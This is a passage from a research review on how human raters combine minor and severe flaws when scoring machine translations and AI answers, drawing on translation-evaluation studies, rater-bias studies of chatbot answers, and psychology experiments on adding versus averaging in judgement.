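If raters do think in four degrees, the cut changes the weights considerably. Under FACET's sum of the raw numbers, two errors of degree 3, which mislead the reader, count as much as three of degree 2, which leave the message mostly clear. After the cut, with WMT's penalties of 2.5 and 10, one error of degree 3 counts as much as four of degree 2, and errors of degrees 3 and 4 carry the same penalty. The same issue arises with the five-point scale in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, which puts minor errors at 2 and 3 and major or critical ones at 4 and 5. If those numbers were added up, a major error would never count as more than two and a half minor ones.

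A rating scheme can add a new kind of flaw before anyone has decided how much it matters. The WMT (2026) translation task attaches instructions to each text, such as to use an informal voice or follow a glossary, and counts any violation as a translation error. That rule alone doesn't determine whether an accurate but overly formal translation has a minor or a major flaw.

Instructions and layout also affect how many flaws raters report. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rate English-to-Japanese translations one at a time, with the ordinary ESA instructions and with a revised version that had clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a colour-coded scale with written descriptions. With the revised version, the translators marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8 and took about 16 seconds longer per segment. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation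 fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The researchers claim that the ranking of systems became more stable, but their own figures are 0.964 for the old version and 0.962 for the new one. Because they made all the changes together, it is unclear which one helped. Under an additive rule, marking a quarter more errors would lower the scores of translations that were no worse.

### How many levels raters can tell apart

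A scheme would not need to sort every flaw into two or three categories if raters could reliably use a finer scale. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested a nine-level scale on AI models' answers to factual questions. The scale runs in steps of 0.5 from 0, for a correct answer, to 4, for an answer with major fabrication. Raters in a pilot study could reliably distinguish six of the levels, and they used 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 less often.

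The pilot is weak evidence for using six levels. It appears to be the one in which a single expert scored 100 answers from three models, and those scores can show which levels that expert uses but not whether other raters would choose the same ones.

In a larger study in the same paper, three experts independently scored 519 answers. Wang reports their agreement as an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. It was 0.66 for a single expert, 0.85 for the average of all three, and 0.374 for a single AI judge. So one expert's severity score is moderately reliable, and the average of three has good reliability, but these figures describe the scale as a whole and don't show that the experts could tell each level from the next.

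Wang argues for keeping all nine levels because merging them drastically changed the order of the models. The correlation with the original order fell to 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. However, the models are ordered by an index of how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises, and this index is sensitive to how it is calculated. Wang reports that fixing the severity at which the calculation starts reversed the direction of a correlation between the index and model size. The changes in model order may therefore be better evidence about the index than about how many levels raters can use.

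Translation raters disagree considerably even with few severity levels. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English data, the most lenient translator gave an average penalty of 3.50 points per segment and the strictest gave 6.27, although all six rated about the same number of segments from each system. Some of that gap must come from raters noticing different errors rather than labelling the same errors differently.

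Raters disagree more often on a severity scale with more levels, but each disagreement changes the score less, so low agreement alone is not a reason to prefer a coarser scale. If two raters disagree about whether an error is minor or major, their MQM scores differ by 4 points, as much as four extra minor errors. On Wang's scale, raters who choose neighbouring levels differ by half a point.

### Instructions for rating AI answers

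Raters using Wang's scale give the whole answer one severity score without listing its flaws, so the scale's definitions determine how flaws combine. An answer scores 2.5 if it contains several wrong claims or one wrong claim that is central to the question, which makes several lesser mistakes count as much as one central one. Above 2.5, the score depends more on the worst flaw. An answer built around a wrong central claim, such as the wrong law in reply to a legal question, scores 3, and an answer that confidently invents much of its content, such as a statute that doesn't exist, scores 4.

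Someone who relies on the wrong law could lose as much as someone who relies on an invented one, so the extra point for fabrication seems to reflect a view that it is a worse kind of failure, whatever its consequences. Wang reports that 39 percent of the severe errors were fabrications but none of the mildest were, and concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind rather than degree. Part of that result follows from the scale, because its top two levels are by definition for fabrications.

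OpenAI's labelling instructions for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, rank kinds of flaw without giving them weights. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, had labellers score each answer from 1 to 7 and tick boxes for faults such as made-up facts. In the final evaluations, labellers were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. They were to prefer a less truthful or harmless answer only if it was much more helpful, the shortfall was slight, and the topic was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice.

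On everyday subjects this rule is compensatory, because a large advantage in helpfulness can make up for a small inaccuracy. On high-stakes subjects it comes close to a strict order of priority, in which helpfulness matters only when answers are equally truthful and harmless. To judge the file function, a labeller would first have to decide whether code that guards a folder is high-stakes, which the wording does not specify.

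OpenAI had used a different order when it collected the training data, telling labellers to put helpfulness first. The reward model therefore learned from comparisons made under different priorities from those OpenAI used to evaluate the finished model. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions could have preferred one answer during training and the other in the evaluation without changing their mind about how serious any flaw was.

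Google's guidelines for the people who rate web pages for its search engine come closer to letting a single flaw decide the rating. Raters consider the experience, expertise and authority behind a page, but trust matters most, and an untrustworthy page gets a low rating on the combined measure however strong it is on the other three. Under a similar rule for code, a rater would mark down the insecure file function however tidy it was, if they noticed the security flaw and regarded it as a question of trust.

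## The weights raters apply in practice

A scorecard's designers choose its five-to-one ratio. When raters list the flaws and also choose the overall rating themselves, a regression can estimate the weights they apply. It finds the weights that, when applied to the number of flaws of each kind, come closest to reproducing the ratings. A correlation is simpler and measures how closely the ratings follow a single count, from 0 for no relationship to −1 when the rating falls in perfect step as the count rises.

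### Error counts and scores from the same raters

The most direct measurement comes from the study in which Kocmi and colleagues introduced ESA. They took English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 competition, 207 segments from each of twelve machine translation systems and one human translator. Eight bilingual speakers marked the errors and scored the segments, and then ten translators from a different supplier did the same.

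The number of major errors in a segment correlated at −0.52 with the rater's score, and the number of minor errors at −0.20. Major errors alone therefore account for about 27 percent of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation), and minor errors alone for about 4 percent. These correlations aren't weights, though, because they also depend on how much each count varies. A flaw that hardly ever appears has a weak correlation with the score even if raters punish it heavily.

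To estimate the weights, Kocmi and colleagues fixed the minor weight at 1, tried a range of weights for major errors, and checked how closely each weighted sum followed the raters' scores. A major weight of 4.8 fit best, close to the 5 in the usual MQM formula. Raters who judged code this way would narrowly prefer the insecure file function to the untidy one, the same result the MQM formula gives.

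This method gives only the ratio, since doubling both weights leaves the correlation unchanged. The study's attention checks give a rough idea of how many points raters deduct. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, so that "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each rater saw both versions, and the mean score fell from 79.5 to 52.6. If a major error lowers the score by about 27 points, the ratio of 4.8 implies that a minor one lowers it by 5 to 6. WMT's 2026 conversion formula deducts less than half as much for either. But random words are probably worse than a typical major error, so 27 points is likely an overestimate.

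Kocmi and colleagues also tried dividing error counts by segment length, as many scorecards do. This weakened the correlation for major errors from −0.52 to −0.37 and for minor errors from −0.20 to −0.13. These raters seem to have responded more to the number of errors than to their density.

### How far to trust the ratio

The raters may have partly learned the ratio in training. Before starting, each had to complete a short tutorial and set the slider as instructed. Most of its examples used the German for "The dog ran outside". Raters had to mark a minor error in the translation "The dog walked outside" and score it 80, and mark a major error in "The dog stayed inside" and score it 20. The minor error lost 20 points and the major one 80, a ratio of 1:4. In another example the word "dog" was missing, which raters had to mark as a major error and score at 5. That error lost 95 points, which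 makes its ratio to the minor error 1:4.75, almost exactly the fitted one.

The raters didn't copy the tutorial's deductions, since the random words lowered scores by 27 points, not 80 or more. One wrong word can ruin a four-word sentence but does less harm to a paragraph. The raters could still have scaled down both deductions and kept the ratio. A second group taught a ratio of 1:2 or 1:10 would have shown how much the tutorial influenced the raters' ratio of 4.8, but Kocmi and colleagues gave every ESA rater the same tutorial.

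The fit also assumes that raters add up penalties, and it would produce a best ratio even if they did something else. The first group of raters marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment, so at least 55 percent of segments had no marked errors and at most 9 percent could have had five or more. When a segment has only one error, adding up penalties and counting only the worst flaw give the same score. The fitted ratio of 4.8 is therefore reasonable evidence that one major error lowers the score about five times as much as one minor error. It is much weaker evidence that five minor errors lower it as much as one major error, because raters rarely saw that many together.

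The tutorial itself departs from the additive rule. One of its translations was correct but sounded unnatural, and raters had to mark no errors and still score it about 70. An additive rule would have given it full marks. The unmarked awkwardness lowered the score more than the minor error did in the first example.

Raters also lowered scores for errors they didn't mark. They marked the random words in only 56 percent of the attention checks but gave the damaged version a lower score in 86 percent. So in at least 30 percent of the checks, they gave a lower score without marking the inserted error, and chance can explain only some of these cases. Kocmi and colleagues see this as an advantage of ESA, because a rater who forgets to mark an error can still lower the score. But anyone trying to recover the weights has to work with incomplete lists of errors.

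Raters probably record minor errors less reliably than major ones. The two groups of ESA raters agreed less often on which segments had minor errors (68 percent) than on which had major ones (85 percent). *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern among the people who rated translations for WMT, and says that when a long translation is nearly perfect, people often disagree about whether a subtle imperfection counts as an error. Random mistakes in counting a flaw weaken the link between the count and the ratings, so a regression tends to underestimate the weight of flaws that raters record unreliably. If the ESA regression underestimated the weight of minor errors more than that of major ones, the true ratio of major to minor weight is somewhat below 4.8.

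Kocmi and colleagues tested only one language pair because of the cost, and thought it unlikely that the results for other pairs would be vastly different.

### Longer lists and similar scores

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* reports on three groups who judged the same English-to-Russian translations from eight sources. WMT's own ESA raters spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked an average of 0.65 errors in it. In-house evaluators, who also used ESA, took two and a half minutes and marked 3.34 errors. Thirteen professional translators, who scored accuracy and fluency separately, took over six minutes and marked 4.66 errors.

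If raters deducted a fixed number of points for each error, longer error lists would produce larger score gaps between good and bad systems. Claude 3.5 outscored Llama 3 70B, the weakest of the eight systems, by 10.3 points among WMT's raters, 12.3 among the in-house evaluators and 10.4 among the professionals (averaging their two scores). But when *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* applied the 1:5 formula to the error lists, the gap in penalties was 2.0, 6.2 and 6.8 respectively. One penalty point therefore corresponded to about 5 points on the slider for WMT's raters, 2 for the in-house evaluators and 1.5 for the professionals.

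Two systems are too few to estimate weights from, but the pattern suggests that how much better raters judge one translation to be than another depends little on how many errors they mark. Similarly, in the German study, the second group of raters marked more than twice as many errors per segment as the first (1.00 against 0.45) but gave a slightly higher average score (84.5 against 81.8). A weight in points per error therefore holds only for raters who search about as thoroughly as those whose ratings it was estimated from. The ratio between the weights may be more stable, but these data can't confirm that.

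The weights also depend on what the rater has to score. When the professionals scored accuracy, their scores had a correlation of −0.65 with the number of errors of meaning and −0.21 with the number of errors of form, such as bad grammar and clumsy phrasing. When they scored fluency, the correlations were −0.27 and −0.61. The raters and their lists of errors were the same both times. These are Kendall correlations, which compare only the order of the scores, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the German study.

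When raters give a single overall rating, each one decides how to weigh errors of meaning against errors of form, unless the instructions specify this. The labels on the ESA slider mostly describe how much meaning a translation preserves, which probably makes errors of meaning count for more. In the Russian data, errors of meaning were also more severe, averaging 3.89 out of 5 against 2.74 for errors of form. Some of the extra weight on major errors may therefore come from the wording of the scale.

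The professionals' own scores also differed from those of the standard formula. Averaged over accuracy and fluency, the professionals scored the human translation and the best machine system equally, at 83.9. The 1:5 formula, applied to the same raters' lists of errors, ranked the human translation third. The human translation's advantage was in fluency, where most errors are less severe and the formula gives them much less weight.

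### Errors that occur together

These figures don't show whether a flaw lowers the score of a bad translation as much as that of a good one. Federico, Negri and colleagues (2014) tested this for types of error, but not for severity labels, in *Assessing the Impact of Translation Errors on Machine Translation Quality*. They used two machine translations of 312 to 437 English sentences into each of Chinese, Arabic and Russian. Three professional translators scored each translation from 1 (incomprehensible) to 5 (perfect), and a fourth marked the errors in four classes: wrong or extra words, missing words, wrong word forms and wrong word order.

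Federico and colleagues use a regression with a weight for each type of error and another for each pair of types, which shows whether the two together lower the rating by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The regression also accounts for some raters being stricter, some systems better and some sentences harder than others. It measures errors as a percentage of sentence length on a logarithmic scale, so one step is a tenfold increase. This scale assumes that raters react more to a rise from 1 to 10 percent than to a rise from 30 to 40 percent, and they report that it made the models fit better.

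When errors occurred together, the total penalty was smaller than the sum of their separate penalties. This was true of every pair of error types for which the model found a statistically significant interaction. The table shows the points lost on the five-point scale for one step of wrong words and one step of missing words.

| Translation into | Wrong words alone | Missing words alone | Sum of the two | Both in one sentence |
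|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.27 | 1.76 | 3.03 | 2.03 |
| Arabic | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.86 | 1.47 |
| Russian | 1.12 | 1.30 | 2.42 | 1.74 |

The discount was between a fifth and a third of the sum. It appeared for all six pairs of error types in Arabic, three in Chinese and two in Russian.

The scale may explain part of this. A Chinese translation with both problems would score 1.26 if the penalties added up, and raters can't go below 1. This explanation works less well for Arabic, where the sum would leave a score of 1.93. Raters may also stop caring about further errors once they have decided that a sentence is bad. If the same is true of severity, an awkward phrase lowers the score less in a translation that already has a major error, and a fit that ignores this will understate how much the phrase lowers the score of an otherwise good one.

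The discounts barely improved predictions, however. On held-out sentences, a model with only the four separate weights missed the raters' scores by an average of 0.59 points for Chinese, 0.77 for Arabic and 0.65 for Russian. Adding the discounts lowered these averages to 0.57, 0.72 and 0.63. A model that used only the total number of errors missed by 0.58, 0.73 and 0.67, so knowing the type of each error was barely more useful than knowing how many there were.

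The raters also disagreed widely. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached about 0.22 for Chinese and Russian and only 0.05 for Arabic. When three trained professionals rarely choose the same score, the fitted weights describe an average that may not match how any one of them judged.

An error's frequency was also a poor guide to its effect on scores. Missing words had the largest effect for Chinese and Russian, although other errors were more frequent.

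### Refusals and factual errors in chatbot answers

Raters of chatbot answers seldom label the severity of flaws, so the available studies compare kinds of flaw instead. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error. A different group, working without a list of errors, scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

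The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of uninformative factors to zero. Six of the ten kinds of error had nonzero weights. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors had a much smaller weight, as did inconsistency, which means misrepresenting material in the request, such as changing an article's facts in a summary.

The four flaws with no weight were also the rarest, each occurring in less than 1 percent of the texts. They included harmful content, which Hosking and colleagues expect raters would mark down if they saw more of it. The regression gave these flaws zero weight because it had too few examples of them. The weight of critical flaws is generally hard to estimate this way, because good systems produce few of them.

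Refusals may weigh so much partly because they are obvious. People checking the same text agreed strongly on whether it was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on whether it had factual errors (0.64). Finding a factual error requires looking up the fact, and the people giving overall scores were not told to look anything up. A low weight on factual errors could therefore mean that raters don't mind them or that they didn't notice them.

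A second experiment supports the second explanation. Hosking and colleagues had models answer in an ordinary, a cautious or an assertive tone, without showing the raters the instruction that set the tone. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves as a stand-in for expert judgement. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

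| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. The researchers admit that their checks aren't an unbiased standard, but the gap is too wide for a few disputed cases to explain. Crowdworkers found inconsistency in 2.6 percent of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 19.3 percent. More assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. In a regression on the crowdworkers' labels, most of the wrong but confident answers would count as free of factual errors, and many of them would have good scores.

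A rater's overall impression can also affect which flaws they report. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written to a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect that people form an impression first and then let it guide their judgment of each kind of error. If so, part of the relationship that a regression finds between flaws and ratings comes from the effect of overall impressions on the flaws raters report.

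### Checking for errors before giving a score

Hosking and colleagues also asked the people who checked for errors to give an overall score at the end. In almost every case, errors correlated more strongly with these scores than with scores from people who had only rated quality. The researchers conclude that checking for particular errors primes raters to take them into account. That is plausible, but some of the difference may arise because the same person marked the errors and gave the score. Someone who dislikes an answer may mark more errors in it and also score it lower, even if the checking didn't change their opinion.

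Comparing average scores is a test that avoids this problem. Raters who had not checked for errors gave Falcon 40B 3.79 and MPT 30B 3.76. Those who had checked gave them 3.66 and 3.77, which reversed the order. Falcon's outputs had more inconsistencies, formatting mistakes and refusals, so priming would predict a change in this direction. The differences are small, and Hosking and colleagues don't test whether they are larger than chance would produce.

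If checking has this effect, the ESA results may overstate how much flaws matter to people who choose between two chatbot answers without a list.

In *HelloBench*, Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) use the same combination of checks and scores to build an automatic judge of long AI-written texts. For each type of task, they wrote four to six yes-or-no questions about the quality of a response. Five annotators answered the questions for texts from four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and then gave each text an overall score based on their answers. The researchers used linear regression to turn these scores into a weight for each question. GPT-4o answers the questions for new texts, and a formula adds up the weights of the questions each text passes.

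Que and colleagues object to the common practice of averaging such checks because it treats every fault as equally important. Their method derives the weights from human scores, and they report that it matches human ratings better than the other automatic methods they tried. But the formula is additive, so it can't represent a rater who would reject a text for failing the most important check. And because the annotators based their scores on the checklist, the weights provide little information about faults it omits.

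### Answers with planted errors

In the regressions so far, the list of flaws came from raters who miss some of them. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by adding the flaws deliberately. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions of about 100 or 50 words, some correct and others with factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. They checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't have the intended flaws. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, while major ones were false claims and bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

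Wu and Aji had the answers compared in pairs by 377 crowdworkers and by 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom they call experts. They report the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. The table shows how many points each flaw lowered an answer's rating relative to a correct answer of 100 words.

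| Change to the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 |
| About three minor factual errors | 59 | 138 |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 |
| Half the length, no errors | 121 | 133 |

Crowdworkers hardly distinguished between minor and major factual errors. The 7-point gap between the two versions means they would prefer the one with minor errors about 51 percent of the time. For experts, the gap was 132 points, which corresponds to 68 percent. The weight ratio, which is the penalty for three major errors divided by the penalty for three minor ones, is about 1.1 for crowdworkers and 2 for experts, both far below 4.8.

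These ratios are rough. The experts judged only 200 pairs, with at least 28 for each version, and they penalized three minor errors more than five times as heavily as one, which may be noise. Wu and Aji's idea of a major error also differs from a translator's. Still, experts who had to choose between two chatbot answers seem to have distinguished minor from major errors less sharply than translators who had just labelled the errors.

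Crowdworkers also penalised a correct answer more for being short than a longer one for containing three major errors. Wu and Aji conclude that judges prefer factual errors to short or ungrammatical answers, but this is true of only some judges. Experts rated an answer with three major errors far below both the short answer and the ungrammatical one. The two groups agreed little more than chance, so we can infer almost nothing about one group from the other's ratio.

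Wu and Aji suggest replacing the single rating with separate ones for accuracy, helpfulness and language, so that good style can't hide false claims. This substantially improved GPT-4's judgments of factual accuracy but brought no significant improvement for crowdworkers, who generally did not check facts unless an error was glaring.

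## Many small flaws against one serious flaw: experiments on judgement

Studies of real ratings are limited to the combinations of flaws that AI systems happen to produce, but psychologists can choose the combinations in an experiment. They can set one grave item against six trivial ones, or add a trivial item to a grave one, and see how the judgement changes. This tests whether people add items, average them or judge by the worst one. Most of the experiments asked students about people, purchases and misfortunes, so they are only indirect evidence about ratings of AI output.

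### Adding and averaging

The psychologist Norman Anderson, whose work from the 1960s onwards shaped this debate, called his approach *information integration theory*. Each piece of information has a value, which is how good or bad it is, and a weight, which is how much it counts. Under an adding rule, a person's judgement is the sum of the weighted values. Under an averaging rule, the person divides that sum by the total weight:

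judgement = (w₀ × s₀ + w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …)

The s terms are values and the w terms are weights. The first pair, s₀ and w₀, stands for the impression the person had before learning anything specific.

If raters add up flaws, an extra minor flaw always counts against an output, but if they average them, it can improve the result, as it did for the insecure file function. A plain average also ignores the number of flaws, which people do take into account. In *Person preference choices* (1971), 35 undergraduates read pairs of descriptions whose adjectives were equally favourable or unfavourable but differed in number, and chose which person they would prefer as a friend. When the adjectives were negative, they tended to prefer the person with fewer of them.

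Averaging can explain why several equally bad traits leave a worse impression than one, if the average includes an initial impression. Seta, Haire and Seta (2008), in *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events*, give the example of someone who starts with an impression of +2 and then learns of traits worth −4 each. After one trait the average is (2 − 4)/2, or −1. After four it is (2 − 16)/5, or −2.8. More traits move the average closer to −4 but never past it. If raters judge like this, each extra nitpick counts for less than the one before, and nitpicks alone can make an answer look only so bad.

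People may also switch between adding and averaging. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, men and women judged economic status from sets of incomes. They rated the set with the larger total as better off when the incomes all belonged to one person or family, but the set with the higher average when the same incomes belonged to different members of a group. By analogy, raters might add up flaws if they see them as damage to one piece of work, but average them if they see them as samples of the model's general competence.

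### Six mild events against one severe one

The third experiment by Seta and colleagues is the closest match to the two file functions. They asked 64 students to think and write about unpleasant events happening to them and then rate how negative they felt, from 0 to 100. The severe event was going on academic probation. The six mild ones included a shower that stays lukewarm, a lost possession and owing someone money. Each student considered only one of the four combinations in the table. The last two columns show what the ratings would have been if students had added or averaged the ratings for single events.

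| Events considered | Mean rating | If students added | If students averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mild | 25.33 | – | – |
| One severe | 63.25 | – | – |
| One severe and one mild | 35.76 | 88.58 | 44.29 |
| Six mild | 55.44 | 151.98 | 25.33 |

One severe event was rated about two and a half times as bad as one mild event, so three mild events would have outweighed it if the ratings simply added up. But even six mild events were rated slightly less bad than the severe one, although the difference was well within what chance could produce. The first mild event added 25 points to the rating, and the other five added an average of 6 points each.

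Adding a mild event to the severe one cut the rating from 63 to 36, which no adding rule can explain. Averaging doesn't fit well either. It can rate six mild events nearly as bad as a severe one only if the initial impression is neutral and heavily weighted, but then a severe event plus a mild one should feel at least as bad as the severe event alone.

A rater who reacted like these students would find the insecure function and the untidy one about equally bad. If the insecure function also had one misspelt comment, they would find it much better than the untidy one. So the experiment supports the view that many minor flaws can match a serious one, and can outweigh a serious flaw paired with a minor one. But with about 16 students in each group, the group averages are imprecise, and Seta and colleagues did not report a direct test of the mixed pair against the six mild events. Some of their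 mild events, such as having too many responsibilities, are also much worse than a misspelt comment.

The other two experiments asked students to choose as well as rate. In the first, 20 students compared a severe event, such as an argument with a partner, with a different severe event, such as major car trouble, plus getting food on their shirt. Fifteen chose the option with two events. In the second experiment, 28 of 37 students made the same choice. But when both options contained only mild events, 29 of 32 students chose one mild event over two. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, but the paper's summary and its statistical test fit only this one.)

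Seta and colleagues conclude that people use both rules, and that the mix depends on how much the items differ. They write the overall reaction as

R = (V₁ × average + V₂ × sumᵗ) / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the strengths of averaging and adding. The exponent t is below 1, so each further item adds less to the sum. When items are similar, the average is obvious and people attend to the total. When items differ a lot, people work harder to find a middle value, and averaging gets stronger. The formula is flexible enough to fit many patterns after the fact, so it is only a useful theory to the extent that the difference between items predicts V₁ and V₂ in advance.

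The mixed pair might have felt less bad because the mild event made the severe one seem less serious. To check this, the researchers asked another group to rate each event in the pair individually. The two ratings added up to 77.68, against 52.63 for a severe event alone. So people's ratings of individual items add up to more than the single overall reaction people give to the same items. An evaluator who labels flaws individually and then scores the whole answer makes both kinds of judgement. Adding a minor flaw to a major one could therefore move a score calculated from the labels and the evaluator's own score in opposite directions.

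### Whether the order of the list matters

An alternative explanation for these results is the *peak-end rule*, the idea that people judge an experience mainly by its worst moment and its last one. Seta and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and others in which participants held a hand in cold water for 60 seconds in one trial, and in another did the same and then kept it in slightly warmer water for 30 more seconds. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more discomfort in total.

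Something similar could happen to a rater who reads a security warning followed by a string of style comments. If so, putting the warning last would help. But in all three experiments by Seta and colleagues, the order of events made no detectable difference, which suggests that a mild item softens a severe one wherever it appears. Their events were separate incidents rather than one continuous experience. The flaws in a list are also separate, but a person reading a long answer from start to finish may experience it as a sequence.

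They also allow that people may ignore a barely negative event when it comes with a very bad one. If so, a critical flaw may look as bad next to a misplaced comma as it does alone. The experiments didn't include an event comparable to a flaw that some raters think nothing can make up for.

### The presenter's paradox

People who put together a list seem not to expect their audience to average the items. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2011) tested this in seven studies, most of them about attractive features. In the first, 11 of 12 people who imagined selling an iPod chose to include one free music download to make the package seem more valuable. Shoppers who saw the package with the download would pay $177 on average, while those who saw it without the download would pay $242. The download had some value, but next to an expensive music player it made the whole offer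 seem cheaper.

In the third study, Weaver and colleagues told 112 students about a highway sign giving the penalty for littering. Some read that it was a $750 fine, and others that it was a $750 fine and two hours of community service. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the fine alone as more severe (5.83) than the fine with community service (5.22). When the researchers asked 29 government employees which of the two penalties they would recommend to curb littering, 25 chose the fine with community service.

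If flaws work like penalties, the study's result implies that listing a nitpick beside a serious error makes the answer look less bad. That is evidence against the view that one critical flaw dominates, but the effect is modest, at about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. An important difference is that the added penalty, two hours of picking up litter, may suggest that the authorities don't take the offence very seriously, whereas a misspelt comment isn't evidence of how serious a security hole is.

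The students each saw one penalty, while the government employees saw both. One penalty was the other with something added, so anyone who compared them could see which was harsher. This may be why the two groups disagreed. In *The presenter's paradox revisited*, Krüger, Mata and Ihmels (2014) propose an account of the paradox based on evaluation mode, which is whether people judge options together or one at a time.

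Comparing options doesn't always prevent averaging, though. In the first two experiments by Seta and colleagues, most of the students who chose between options still preferred the one with the extra mild event. The options contained different severe events, so neither was plainly the other with an event added. Two chatbot answers to the same question usually have different flaws too, so a rater who compares them side by side could still average.

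Seta and colleagues expected people to add when the items share a unit. People choosing between losing $100 and losing $90 and then $20 can easily see that the second is worse. This would suggest that raters will add penalty points shown next to each flaw. But Weaver and colleagues found that people averaged even when the items shared a unit. Students rated a scholarship of $1,750 in tuition credit as more generous than the same scholarship plus $15 for textbooks, by 4.29 to 3.34 out of 7. Again, each student saw only one version.

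The instructions people receive also seem to affect which rule they use. In a fifth study, Weaver and colleagues told some of 102 students to memorise the parts of the scholarship and others to form a general impression. Those who memorised the parts judged more as if adding, and those who formed an impression judged more as if averaging. Raters who mark every flaw before they score are closer to the first group, and raters who pick the better of two answers are closer to the second. That would help explain why sums of penalties fit ESA raters' scores fairly well, and it implies that they might fit quick preferences less well. However, none of the participants was judging the quality of a text.

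### When the worst item counts for more

Experiments on moral judgement point the other way. *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972) used 16 kinds of bad behaviour that 81 students had rated one by one. The students rated keeping a dime found in a telephone booth the least wrong, at 8.79 on a scale where lower numbers are worse, and poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barks the most wrong, at 1.95. Other students then judged how wrong it would be to do two of these things. In one experiment, 100 students rated 25 pairs, and in another, 38 students rated 64 pairs twice each.

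An averaging model's predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.94 and 0.95. Birnbaum points out that this is weak support for the model, since any rule in which a worse item leads to a worse rating would produce a high correlation. He therefore looked at where the predictions missed.

The more the two acts differed in seriousness, the further the rating fell from what averaging predicted towards the rating of the worse act. Once a pair contained a serious act, the other act made less difference. This was true of 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment. A model with an extra term for the gap between the acts left less than half as much unexplained error as simple averaging did.

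To check whether students had simply run out of room at the bottom of the scale, Birnbaum dropped every pair that contained either of the two worst acts, changed the labels in the second experiment to leave more room for serious wrongs, and rescaled the ratings mathematically. The pattern remained each time, which makes it more convincing than the similar pattern that Federico and colleagues found when translation errors occurred together. The bottom of a five-point scale may partly explain their result.

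Birnbaum favours an explanation based on certainty. People agree closely about how bad it is to poison a dog and much less about milder acts, so they judge the pair closer to the act whose badness is clearer. He also mentions that serious wrongs may have more weight because someone has to act on them, for instance by punishing the wrongdoer, or because they are rare and so reveal more about the person.

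All three reasons could apply to critical flaws. A security hole needs fixing before anyone can use the code, and it is rarer than a badly named variable. Specialists may also be surer that it is bad, but a rater who can't tell whether a suspected hole is real may be far more certain about spelling mistakes. If the certainty explanation is right, spelling mistakes would then influence that rater more.

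This result suggests that a serious flaw counts for more than a minor one but doesn't decide the rating alone, because the milder act still affected the ratings. The students judged only pairs, so the study can't show how many mild acts would match one serious act.

It also conflicts with the third experiment by Seta and colleagues, in which the mixed pair was rated 35.76, closer to the mild event than the simple average of 44.29. The difference may come from the task, since Birnbaum's students judged how wrong certain acts were, while the other participants reported how they would feel about their own bad luck. Judging an AI answer seems more like judging an act. Birnbaum's students also rated dozens of pairs, and in the first experiment they read the whole list before starting, so they knew the range of cases, as experienced raters do.

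A serious fault can also outweigh good qualities. In *Negative salience in impressions of character*, Richey, Koenigs and Richey (1975) gave people different amounts of favourable and unfavourable information about a stranger's behaviour. One negative act cancelled out five positive ones, leaving an impression not significantly better than the one left by five positive and five negative acts. Ratings were lower than simple averaging predicted, except in two cases where averaging also predicted a negative impression.

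Richey and colleagues' comparison suggests that one grave error in a mostly correct answer would dominate the overall judgement, and that a lot of good material would do little to offset it. But it also suggests that the first bad act has the largest effect, so a rater might react almost as strongly to the first minor flaw in an otherwise perfect answer. The study used negative acts rather than graded flaws, and its participants judged a stranger's character rather than a text. One mistake in a long program is probably weaker evidence about the rest of the program than one cruel act is about a person's character.

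Some professional assessments don't leave this weighing to the assessor. If a clinical examination has a must-pass item, such as checking a patient's allergies before giving a drug, a student who misses it fails, however well they do on everything else. A grant reviewer who scores separate criteria and then gives an overall score has much more freedom to average the scores or let the lowest one decide.

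### The dilution effect and its failed replication

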